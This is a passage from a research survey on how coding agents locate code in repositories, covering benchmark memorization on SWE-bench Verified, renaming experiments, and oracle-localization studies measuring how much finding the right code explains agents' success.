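Several studies found that failing agents repeat themselves. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* describes unproductive loops that resemble SWE-agent's repeated failed edits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, three edits in a row made up 11.6% of Gemini CLI's three-step sequences in failed runs and 4.5% in successful ones. Failed runs also took longer for all four agents in that study.

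There is less agreement about whether agents search too much or too little. SWE-agent tended to keep editing when it should have looked elsewhere, while Claude Code searched more and edited less when it failed. These were different models working on different bugs, so both findings could be correct, and a limit on searching might help one agent and harm another.

The categories also overlap, which makes their frequencies hard to combine. The MySQL-only repair would probably count as too narrow a fix under SWE-agent's definitions. *Beyond Accuracy* would count it as a localization failure because the agent left needed files unchanged, and *CONTEXTBENCH* describes it as a gap in exploration. The share of failures attributed to navigation therefore depends partly on which definitions are used.

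Some apparent search failures are problems with the answer's format. In Zhan and colleagues' results on MM-IssueLoc, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first five files included all the needed ones for 37.4% of issues in the OpenHands scaffold and 18.7% in the simpler mini-swe-agent scaffold. But only 47.1% of its answers in mini-swe-agent were valid, compared with 98.6% in OpenHands. Among valid answers alone, the success rates would be about 38% in OpenHands and 40% in mini-swe-agent, so the results give little reason to think the model searched worse in mini-swe-agent.

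## Whether the agent finds the code or remembers it

A model may have read Django's code, its issues and the developers' fixes during training. Given one of those issues, it may go straight to the faulty file because it remembers the fix, and its run will look like very efficient search. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved with mini-swe-agent. Memory could explain this, but some of the issues may have named the file, and in others the first text search may have found it.

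A model can also know a project's layout without remembering any particular fix, or guess a file's name from common naming conventions. On a company's private code, it can guess names but can't recall the layout, so scores on popular repositories are doubtful evidence of how well an agent would navigate an unfamiliar one.

### Naming the faulty file without the repository

One way to test for memory is to withhold the repository. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the text of an issue. Each model had to name one file that needed changing, and its answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were right for 60% to 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest.

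Liang and colleagues repeated the test on issues from other sources. These are the results according to the paper's charts, with averages over the ten models:

| Source of the issues | Range across models | Average | Average without issues that give away the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
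| Seven other popular Python projects | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Eleven C# projects | 20–36% | 25.1% | 12.1% |

(The paper's text puts the highest score on the seven other Python projects at 53%, slightly below the chart.)

The models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects, so knowing Django well doesn't seem to explain their high scores on Verified. The models more likely remembered particular issues, although Liang and colleagues see signs of both kinds of memory. The comparison is imperfect. Newer issues may concern code that developers wrote after the models were trained, and the paper doesn't report the sizes of the seven other projects, which include the very large PyTorch.

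A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model remembers the fix. In one issue, a user complains that scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects an option, and the example code imports `linear_model`. A programmer who had never seen the fix could guess `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. But such guesses should work about equally well on other Python projects, and the lead on Verified grew from 17 to 21 points when Liang and colleagues excluded issues containing file paths or import statements.

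Another test was whether models could reproduce the fixes from memory. Given only the lines just before a change, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some changed blocks are very short, so a strong model could write a few of them without having seen them.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 named every changed file for 65% of the Verified issues, but for only 12% of 500 issues from five other Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain.

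That fivefold difference probably overstates the role of memory. Most Verified issues need a change to only one file, and this measure counts an answer as wrong if it misses any changed file. Claude 3.5 named at least one changed file for 73% of the Verified issues and 43% of the others. The gap is still large, even though issues with several changed files offer more chances to name one correctly.

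### OpenAI's evidence of memorized fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, mainly because of memorization and the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the memorized detail that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

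OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and the tests, and it varied its questions to draw out details. A separate model judged how much each answer revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself in the strongest cases.

For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for an issue in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone, and an agent that remembers this much doesn't need to search for the code.

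OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a similar exercise, in which human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and looked for details the model could not have taken from the prompt. They found such details in more than 65% of the Verified tasks for every model tested. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, so it probably includes some good guesses.

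OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the issue left out. It initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro partly because memorization seemed much rarer there, and none of the models could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of broken tasks, not memorization.

### Making a known repository unfamiliar

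These tests show that models remember some tasks, but not how much the memory helps an agent that can search. Chen and colleagues studied this by changing how the repositories in Verified look while keeping what the code does. They made four kinds of changes:

- **Issue text.** A language model reworded the issue, and a second model checked that no requirement was missing.
- **Names.** A program replaced the project's own names for files, folders, classes and functions. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, with `Ledger` replacing `Query` in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stayed the same.
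- **Order.** A program shuffled the functions and classes within a file, except where one had to come before another for the code to load.
- **Code.** A coding agent rewrote the code around the bug in a different style without fixing the bug.

The new names exist only in what the agent sees. A translator replaces the real names in the issue and in every command's output, then restores the real names in the agent's commands before they run. A text search for a function named in the issue therefore still works.

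Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if the task's tests that had passed still passed and its tests for the bug still failed. Human reviewers also checked 100 random examples of each kind of change. To limit the cost, the researchers reordered only the files involved in the gold patch and rewrote only the code related to it.

They ran four models in mini-swe-agent, with three differently altered versions of each task. The table shows the share of tasks resolved. For Gemini, they used only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization:

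| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

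The four changes together lowered the resolve rate by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little difference. If the models were using memorized fixes, their recall apparently depended more on the names in the project than on the issue's wording.

The agents also took about twice as many actions, with GPT-5.4-mini's average rising from 11 to 20 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. Between 82% and 84% of the extra actions went to moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small experiments to learn how the code behaved. Other studies found that agents spend only about half of a normal run on exploration, so most of the added difficulty was in finding and understanding the code.

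A Django issue shows the difference. Django generates methods such as `get_FOO_display` for certain fields, and a user complained that one of these overwrote their own method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` directly in `django/db/models/` and found the faulty file. In the altered version, that file was `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the method name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. There, the agent listed folders, read tests and configuration files, and built a small example to check its understanding. It submitted the same fix both times, but took 217 actions in the altered version and 37 in the original.

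### Whether strange names are harder for anyone

The drop in scores may have another cause, which is that the new names are misleading. A reader can tell from `QuerySet` that the class has something to do with database queries, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. An engineer who had never heard of Django would also find the renamed code harder. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that renaming makes people worse at working with code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites a study of older code models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings.

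*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) measured the effect of replacing names in small programs, where there is no repository to search. On one set of classes, GPT-4o's score for describing what a class was for fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. Models also became worse at predicting a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. Le and colleagues suspect that names help models recall similar code from training, so even this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the names' meaning from the effect of memory.

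RepoMirage shows that a large drop in resolve rate can come from a harder search. Li and colleagues altered Verified repositories without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, hid the file to be fixed among near-copies, and moved constants into separate data files. The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The changes also removed features of the code that the models might have remembered, but they would have slowed down any reader.

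Chen and colleagues tried to rule out strange names or the translator as the main obstacle by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after its release, which it could not have memorized. The model resolved 17.27% of them in both the original and the altered repositories. It used only 8% more actions in the altered ones, compared with 76% more on Verified. If the names or the translator were the main obstacle, the increase in actions should have been similar on both sets.

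This is good evidence for memory, but the test is small, since GPT-5.4-mini resolved only 19 of the new issues. Losing the same proportion as on Verified would have meant four or five fewer, a difference that chance could hide. The smaller increase in actions is more convincing, although the two sets contain different issues and the test covered only one model.

A test by Chen and colleagues fits the rival explanation better. It used 144 questions about the code of three projects outside SWE-bench, so the models could not have memorized SWE-bench fixes for those projects. GPT-5.4-mini's score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of the new names. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model used 43% more actions.

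Both explanations are probably partly right. The drop of 6 to 14 points is an imperfect measure of memory, since some of it comes from losing helpful names. It may also leave out some of memory's effect, because a model could still recognize a Django issue from the behaviour it describes. A better test would change the names in a private repository that no model had seen, and compare the drop there with the drop on Django.

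### What memory does to tool comparisons

If a model already knows where the bug is, a search tool can save it a few steps but can't help it find anything new. Prathifkumar and colleagues' data give a simple example. They also ran their test with a list of the repository's files, which is about the most basic navigation aid there is. These are the shares of issues for which Claude 3.5 named at least one changed file:

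| Source of the issues | Issue text only | With the list of files | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 10.8 |
| Five other Python projects | 43.0% | 68.6% | 25.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 52.3 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 40.0 |

The list helped modestly on Verified but more than doubled the score on the January issues, so testing only on Verified would understate its benefit. Part of the difference is that Claude 3.5 had less room to improve on Verified. The pattern is also weaker for naming every changed file, where the gain was 11 points on Verified and 9 to 26 on the other sets.

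Memory may also help some tools more than others. A model trained on a project's code can supply many distinctive names for `grep` to find, which could be one reason why plain text search does so well on Verified. A graph or an embedding index depends less on guessing names, so its advantage over `grep` could be larger on private code. But private code may also have poor names and few comments, which would make embeddings less useful too.

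Choosing another benchmark only partly solves the problem. Bhola and colleagues tested their index on tasks from outside Verified and deleted the developers' fixes from each repository's Git history. They also excluded five runs in which the agent had looked up an old commit that changed the files to be fixed. These precautions stop an agent from reading the answer in the repository, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

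Their results by language show how this could distort a comparison. In Python, the index raised the share of tasks with a needed file among the first five files from 42% to 83%, but the resolve rate barely rose. In Go, file finding improved by a similar amount and the resolve rate rose much more. Claude Opus 4.7 may have seen enough of the Python projects in training to fix the same issues without the index. The groups are small, though, so the difference could easily have another cause.

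Some evidence also points against a large hidden benefit. Cursor tested semantic search live in its users' own codebases, where a model is much less likely to remember the code, and the average gain was still small. The test didn't measure search directly, so it can't rule out a larger effect on difficult searches.

A direct test would be to run two search tools on both the original and the renamed repositories and check whether the performance gap between the tools changes. Chen and colleagues used only a shell agent, and they would need to extend their translator to support tools such as language servers. An easier precaution is to report how well the model does without the repository. Fattha and colleagues did this for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored about three times as high when it could explore the repository as when it could not, so most of that result came from searching the code.

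## How much of an agent's success comes from finding the code

In most of the experiments that have tested this directly, telling an agent where the fix belongs removed between a tenth and a fifth of its failures. Yet agents that never see the right code rarely succeed. Both results can be true because an agent has to find the code and then fix it. Occasionally it succeeds without finding the code the developers changed, because a fix elsewhere also works or because the model remembers the project. Its chance of success is therefore:

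```
P(resolve) = P(find) × P(fix, if found)
             + P(miss) × P(fix, if missed)
```

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, provide figures for this formula. They ran the Agentless pipeline with the model DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Agentless resolved 38.1% of the issues for which it had located code overlapping the developers' fix, and 1.2% of the others. Its overall resolve rate was 28.0%, so it must have located the right code for about 73% of the issues:

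```
0.73 × 0.381 + 0.27 × 0.012 = 0.28
```

Agentless hardly ever succeeded without finding the code, but most of its failures happened after the search had succeeded. Perfect search, with nothing else changed, would raise the resolve rate only to 38.1%, while fixing every bug it already located would raise the rate to about 73%.

The first of those estimates assumes that hard-to-find bugs are as easy to fix as the others, which is doubtful, but it was close to the measured result. When Zhao and colleagues gave Agentless the right lines for every issue, it resolved 40.3%.

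An agent can sometimes resolve an issue without finding the code that the developers changed. KGCompass, a system that searches a graph of the repository, resolved 17.1% of issues when it missed the lines the developers had changed and 45.5% when it found them.

### When the agent sees only what a search found

As part of their SWE-Explore benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a repair depends on search. Each search system named up to five regions of code for each of 150 issues. The researchers then blanked out all the other lines in those files, hid every other file, and had mini-swe-agent write a patch without letting it search further.

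| Source of the visible code | Type | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference regions | – | 59.7% |
| Codex | General coding agent | 50.3% |
| mini-swe-agent | General coding agent | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | General coding agent | 47.7% |
| AweAgent | General coding agent | 41.3% |
| CoSIL | Specialized search agent | 59.3% |
| OrcaLoca | Specialized search agent | 45.3% |
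| LocAgent | Specialized search agent | 44.7% |
| AutoCodeRover | Specialized search agent | 44.7% |
| TF-IDF | Keyword ranking | 26.0% |
| BM25 | Keyword ranking | 12.7% |
| Random regions | – | 4.7% |

(The paper's text describes averages over two patch-writing models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the table's caption lists only GPT-5.4.)

The 55-point gap between random regions and reference regions is strong evidence that an agent needs the right code. But the general coding agents' own searches came within 9 to 18 points of the reference. Even with the reference regions, the agent failed on 40% of the issues, although strong agents had already solved each of them at least twice. Some of those failures probably happened because the agent could not look up anything outside the regions.

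Zhang and colleagues also found that systems with better search scores tended to have more repairs. The correlation with the resolve rate was 0.950 for the share of returned lines that a successful agent had read, and 0.925 for file recall. These figures don't establish that better search caused the extra repairs. There are few systems, and random selection and keyword ranking do badly on nearly every measure, which by itself produces a high correlation. When the researchers compared only the systems' rankings, the correlations fell to 0.739 and 0.695.

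OrcaLoca also fits the pattern poorly. It found 13% of the reference files, compared with 14% for TF-IDF, but the agent resolved 45.3% of issues when given the code OrcaLoca found and 26.0% when given the code TF-IDF found. OrcaLoca may have been better at picking the one file that needed changing, which file recall would not measure.

A second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the visible code. They removed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reference regions, and in some runs replaced them with random code. On the easier of two sets of 150 issues, the resolve rate was low when half or less of the regions remained, but rose sharply when three quarters did. From that point on, adding random code made little difference. On the harder set, showing the agent more of the reference regions changed the resolve rate much less.

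Missing code therefore did more harm than irrelevant code, the opposite of what Cognition reports for its search model. Both findings may be right, because Cognition's main agent can search again for a missing file and the agent in this test could not.

### Telling the agent which files to change

An ordinary agent can keep searching, so it often finds the code eventually. To measure how often it doesn't, researchers tell the agent where the developers made their fix, a method called oracle localization. The method goes back to the first SWE-bench paper, in which Jimenez and colleagues put the files the developers had changed directly into the prompt. Their models could not run commands, so the files replaced the search completely. In newer experiments, the agent usually gets the location as a hint and can still explore.

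In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) ran mini-swe-agent with three open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. In one set of runs, the prompt listed the files that the developers had changed. In two other sets, it listed files that a small model, Qwen4B or Gemma4E4B, had chosen after searching the repository.

| Repair model | No hint | Files from Qwen4B | Files from Gemma4E4B | Correct files |
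|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 43.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| All three | 44.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |

The correct files raised the resolve rate by 7.7 points. The models differ in how much room they have to improve, so it helps to express the gain as a share of the failures:

```
share removed = (with hint − without hint) / (100 − without hint)
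              = (52.4 − 44.7) / (100 − 44.7)
              = 14%
```

Of the 1,500 pairs of runs, 230 went from failure to success when the agent had the correct files and 114 went from success to failure, a net gain of 116. The correct files probably did not cause most of the 114 failures, because Al Awad and Ivanov ran each set-up only once and agents resolve somewhat different issues each time they run. The same variation must account for some of the 230 successes, so the net gain is a better estimate of the effect of providing the files.

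Saved time may explain part of that effect. A run counted as a failure if it had no valid patch after 30 minutes, and runs with the correct files were about two and a half minutes shorter on average. Some agents may have been able to find the code without help, but too late to finish the repair.

The results with predicted files fit that explanation. The small models' first choice was correct for only 61% to 65% of the issues, but their hints produced more than half the gain that the correct files did. A reasonable starting point seems to help even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the agent can look elsewhere.

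### Location compared with other hints

Li and colleagues compared location with four other kinds of help in their ORACLE-SWE experiments. They extracted five hints from the benchmarks:

- **Edit location:** the lines that the gold patch changes.
- **Execution context:** the chain of function calls that leads to the fault.
- **API usage:** the functions that the gold patch calls, with their definitions.
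- **Regression tests:** the existing tests that must still pass, and the command to run them.
- **Reproduction tests:** the tests that fail until someone fixes the issue, with their code and the command to run them.

In one experiment, researchers gave SWE-agent one hint at a time on 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench Pro, and told it to trust the hint fully.

| Hint | Bug fixes resolved | New features resolved | Refactoring resolved | Share of bug-fix failures removed |
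|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% | – |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% | 8% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% | 18% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% | 19% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% | 22% |
| Reproduction tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% | 57% |

Li and colleagues do not say which models these figures combine. The starting rates are low for GPT-5, which resolves over 70% of Verified, so an older model such as GPT-4o, which they also tested, may strongly affect the figures.

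Giving the agents the location removed 18% of the bug-fix failures, close to the 14% in Al Awad and Ivanov's test. Giving them the reproduction tests removed three times as many. These agents had more trouble working out exactly what the new code had to do than where it belonged.

With all five hints, SWE-agent resolved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tried. The models could therefore write almost all of the fixes once they had enough information, and most failures came from lacking it. The location of the code was only one part of that information.

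The hints also affect each other. On the Python tasks from Pro, GPT-5 resolved 56.8% with the reproduction and regression tests, and 80.0% with the reproduction tests and the edit location. Regression tests add little, so the location seems to have added more than 20 points for an agent that already knew what its fix had to do. With the location and only the regression tests, GPT-5 resolved 29.1%, which suggests that an agent often can't use the location if it doesn't know what the fix has to do.

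The credit can't be divided exactly between finding and fixing. Reproduction tests, for example, also help with the search. The agent read an average of 8.0 files per task without hints and 4.0 with the edit location. With the reproduction tests it read 4.4, probably because the tests name the functions they call. Some of the benefit in the last row of the table therefore comes from better localization.

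Besides the lines to edit, an agent has to find the functions its fix should use. About 82% of the functions in the API hints, excluding language built-ins, came from the repository itself, so an agent without the hints would have to search for them. GPT-5 resolved 48.2% of the Python tasks from Pro when it had the edit location and these functions, 19 points more than with the location and regression tests. If "finding the code" includes finding the helpers that a good fix would use, it accounts for more than 18% of the failures. But listing the functions in the gold patch reveals part of the solution, so this comparison overstates what better search alone could do.

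### Giving a pipeline the right lines

Zhao and colleagues tested exact locations in Agentless and two other systems that retrieve code before writing a patch: KGCompass, and ExpeRepair, which also retrieves records of past repairs. They added the lines changed by the gold patch to the code that each system had collected, without revealing the new code. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Lite:

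| System | Resolved alone | Resolved with the right lines | Share of failures removed | At least one of ten patches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 17% | 51.0% |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 19% | 56.3% |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 9% | 48.7% |

The last column shows how well each system could have done if it had been given the correct lines of code, ten attempts, and a perfect way to choose the best attempt. Even then, all three would have failed on more than 40% of the issues.

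The benefit was larger in one test with another model, GPT-4.1. Giving KGCompass the right lines raised the number of issues it resolved from 55 to 126, removing 29% of its failures. Agentless went from 74 to 109, removing about 15% of its failures.

How a system presents the code can matter as much as whether it has the right code. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues put each system's results into the same repair prompt. Adding the right lines raised Agentless's resolve rate only from 35.7% to 37.0%, but the rate reached 51.0% when they also used a standard method to select and arrange the surrounding code. KGCompass rose from 17.0% to 50.3% with the addition of the right lines alone. Adding the correct location therefore raised the resolve rate by about 1 to 33 points, depending on what else the prompt contained.

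Related code also helped. Agentless produced at least one correct patch for 51.0% of the issues when it had the right lines, and for 60.7% when Zhao and colleagues added the related issues and methods that KGCompass retrieves. Adding the same amount of filler text instead left the rate at 51.0%, so the longer prompt does not explain the improvement. Adding material about a different issue in the same repository lowered the rate to 49.3%.

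### Where failed repairs first go wrong

Al Mamun and Uddin appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that localization causes most failures. They replaced Agentless's file selection with their own search system, BLAgent, and ran the pipeline with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They then examined 177 Lite issues for which it had produced an incorrect patch, and recorded the first stage at which each run departed from the developers' fix:

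| First stage that went wrong | Share of the 177 issues |
|---|---|
| Choosing the file | 10.7% |
| Choosing the function | 44.6% |
| Choosing the line | 26.6% |
| Writing the patch | 18.1% |

By this count, 82% of the failures began with localization. In Yang and colleagues' labels for SWE-agent's failed runs, the share was less than a quarter.

But the first mistake in a run may not be the only one. A model that chose the wrong function might also have written a bad fix in the right one. Zhao and colleagues' experiment tests this by giving the same pipeline the right lines, though with a different model. This removed 17% of the pipeline's failures rather than 82%.

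Al Mamun and Uddin's categories also count some other problems as localization failures. To judge the line stage, they compared the first line changed by the model's patch with the first line changed by the developers. A model that read the right line but edited a different one because it misdiagnosed the bug would count as having failed to find the right line. Some failures at the function stage were formatting errors. For one SymPy issue, the model named the correct function, but Agentless could not parse its answer.

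In one case, a rerun confirmed that the location was the whole problem. Agentless had edited line 309 of Django's `response.py`, but the fault was near line 229. With the line number corrected, the model wrote a working patch. The other issues were not rerun this way, so it isn't clear how many of them a corrected location would have fixed.

Their comparison of the two file-selection methods is stronger evidence. In the best of three runs for each, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues with its own file selection and 115 with BLAgent's, a reduction of about 9% in failures. Over the three pairs of runs, 92 repairs succeeded only with BLAgent's files, and in 40 of those cases Agentless's own method had missed the right file. Another 55 repairs succeeded only with Agentless's own files, and BLAgent had missed the right file in two of those.

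Better file selection led to some extra repairs. But in the other 52 of the 92 cases, both methods had included the right file, so the difference came from a later step or from chance.

### Adding a diagnosis to the location

If agents often reach the right place without knowing what to change, a search tool might help more by explaining the bug as well. SHERLOC, the search agent that Tamoyan and colleagues built, does this. They gave its locations and diagnoses to five repair models in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also had GPT-5.2 write diagnoses after reading the gold patch, to estimate how much a near-perfect diagnosis would help. These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the two scaffolds:

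| Repair model | No hint | SHERLOC's findings | Diagnosis based on the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.7% | 49.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.9% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 47.1% | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62.3% | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.3% | 68.8% | 88.5% |

SHERLOC's findings raised the resolve rate by 4.4 points on average. The paper's headline gain of 5.95 points is a less useful guide because it uses the better of two results for each model and scaffold. One of those results uses only the findings that GPT-5.2 rated highly after seeing the gold patch, which a developer would not have for a new issue.

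The diagnoses based on the gold patch removed about half of all failures, far more than the location did in most other experiments. But they also describe the solution, so they test whether a model can carry out a fix that another model has already worked out. The result still supports ORACLE-SWE's finding that agents fail more often because they don't know what to change than because they can't write the code.

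It is harder to tell how much of SHERLOC's own benefit comes from the diagnosis. Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent resolved 44.7% of the issues without SHERLOC's help, 50.8% when given SHERLOC's locations and an explanation of the cause, and 54.0% when given the full findings, including a suggested fix. Tamoyan and colleagues did not test the locations alone, so the initial 6-point gain could come from either the locations or the explanation.

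The strongest repair model, MiniMax-M2.5, did worse when given SHERLOC's findings. It had little to gain from them, because in SWE-agent it already chose a correct file for 89.6% of the issues without help, while SHERLOC's first choice was correct for 88.4%.

### Whether the hints are a fair test

If an agent ignores a hint, these experiments understate the value of knowing the location. Al Awad and Ivanov let their agents look elsewhere, so this may have happened in some runs. But Li and colleagues told their agent to trust the hints, and the location removed only a slightly larger share of the failures. When Tamoyan and colleagues instead gave each agent a location and diagnosis from an unrelated issue, MiniMax-M2.5's resolve rate in SWE-agent fell from 74.4% to 61.0%, so hints affect even a strong model, including when they are wrong.

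An agent given the correct files still has to find the right lines. In SHERLOC's results, agents did much better when the hint covered all the lines that needed changing than when it only named the right files. Experiments that provide only files could therefore underestimate the benefit of knowing all the lines to change. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did provide the lines, though, and this removed 9% to 19% of the failures in most cases. The studies used different models and issues, so they don't show exactly how much the lines added, but the added benefit doesn't seem large.

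The reproduction tests raise a more serious problem, because benchmark tests often check for details that the issue doesn't mention. An agent that can read the tests may learn requirements it couldn't have worked out otherwise. Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the software should do, leaving out the specific checks, and the benefit fell by only 4%. They also inspected 50 patches by hand and had GPT-5 check the rest, and found none that satisfied the tests without solving the issue.

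These checks make it unlikely that agents were just copying expected values from the tests. But the summary also came from the real tests, so it could still fill in details missing from the issue. Vague issues, rather than the agent's reasoning, probably caused some of the failures that the tests removed.

In a further experiment, a stronger model wrote each kind of hint from the issue and the repository, without the real tests, and a weaker model then attempted the repair. On samples of 100 tasks per benchmark, the stronger model's reproduction tests raised the weaker model's resolve rate by 19 to 28 points, compared with 6 to 12 points for its edit locations. Reproduction tests therefore helped more than edit locations even without access to hidden requirements. Some of the gain may still have come from the stronger model's understanding of the issue, since writing a good test requires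 understanding the bug fairly well.

Agents have more room to improve at writing tests than at finding code. When Li and colleagues compared agents' hints with the correct ones, the agents had found 74.9% of the files and 48.2% of the lines to edit. Only 20.5% of the agents' reproduction tests covered the issue fully, and over half missed some cases.

### What changes with stronger models

The 10% to 20% range comes mainly from open models and older ones such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. None of these experiments gave the correct location to a frontier model from late 2026.

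The best score on SWE-bench Verified is already 97.0%, so a perfect location hint could add at most 3 points to it. Newer models also find more of the code without help, as Warrier and colleagues saw when they reran Agentless's localization.

The share of failures due to search could still rise, even as the number of failures falls. If models improve faster at writing fixes than at exploring large repositories, a growing share of the remaining failures will be on issues where the code is hard to find.

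The FastContext tests provide the closest evidence for a more recent model. Adding a separate search model eliminated about 11% of GPT-5.4's failures on SWE-bench Multilingual and 5% on SWE-Bench Pro. The search model made mistakes, so giving GPT-5.4 the correct locations might have helped more. However, some of the gain may have come from the extra instructions in the prompt. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the oracle test with a current model, using private repositories and issues that require changes to several files.
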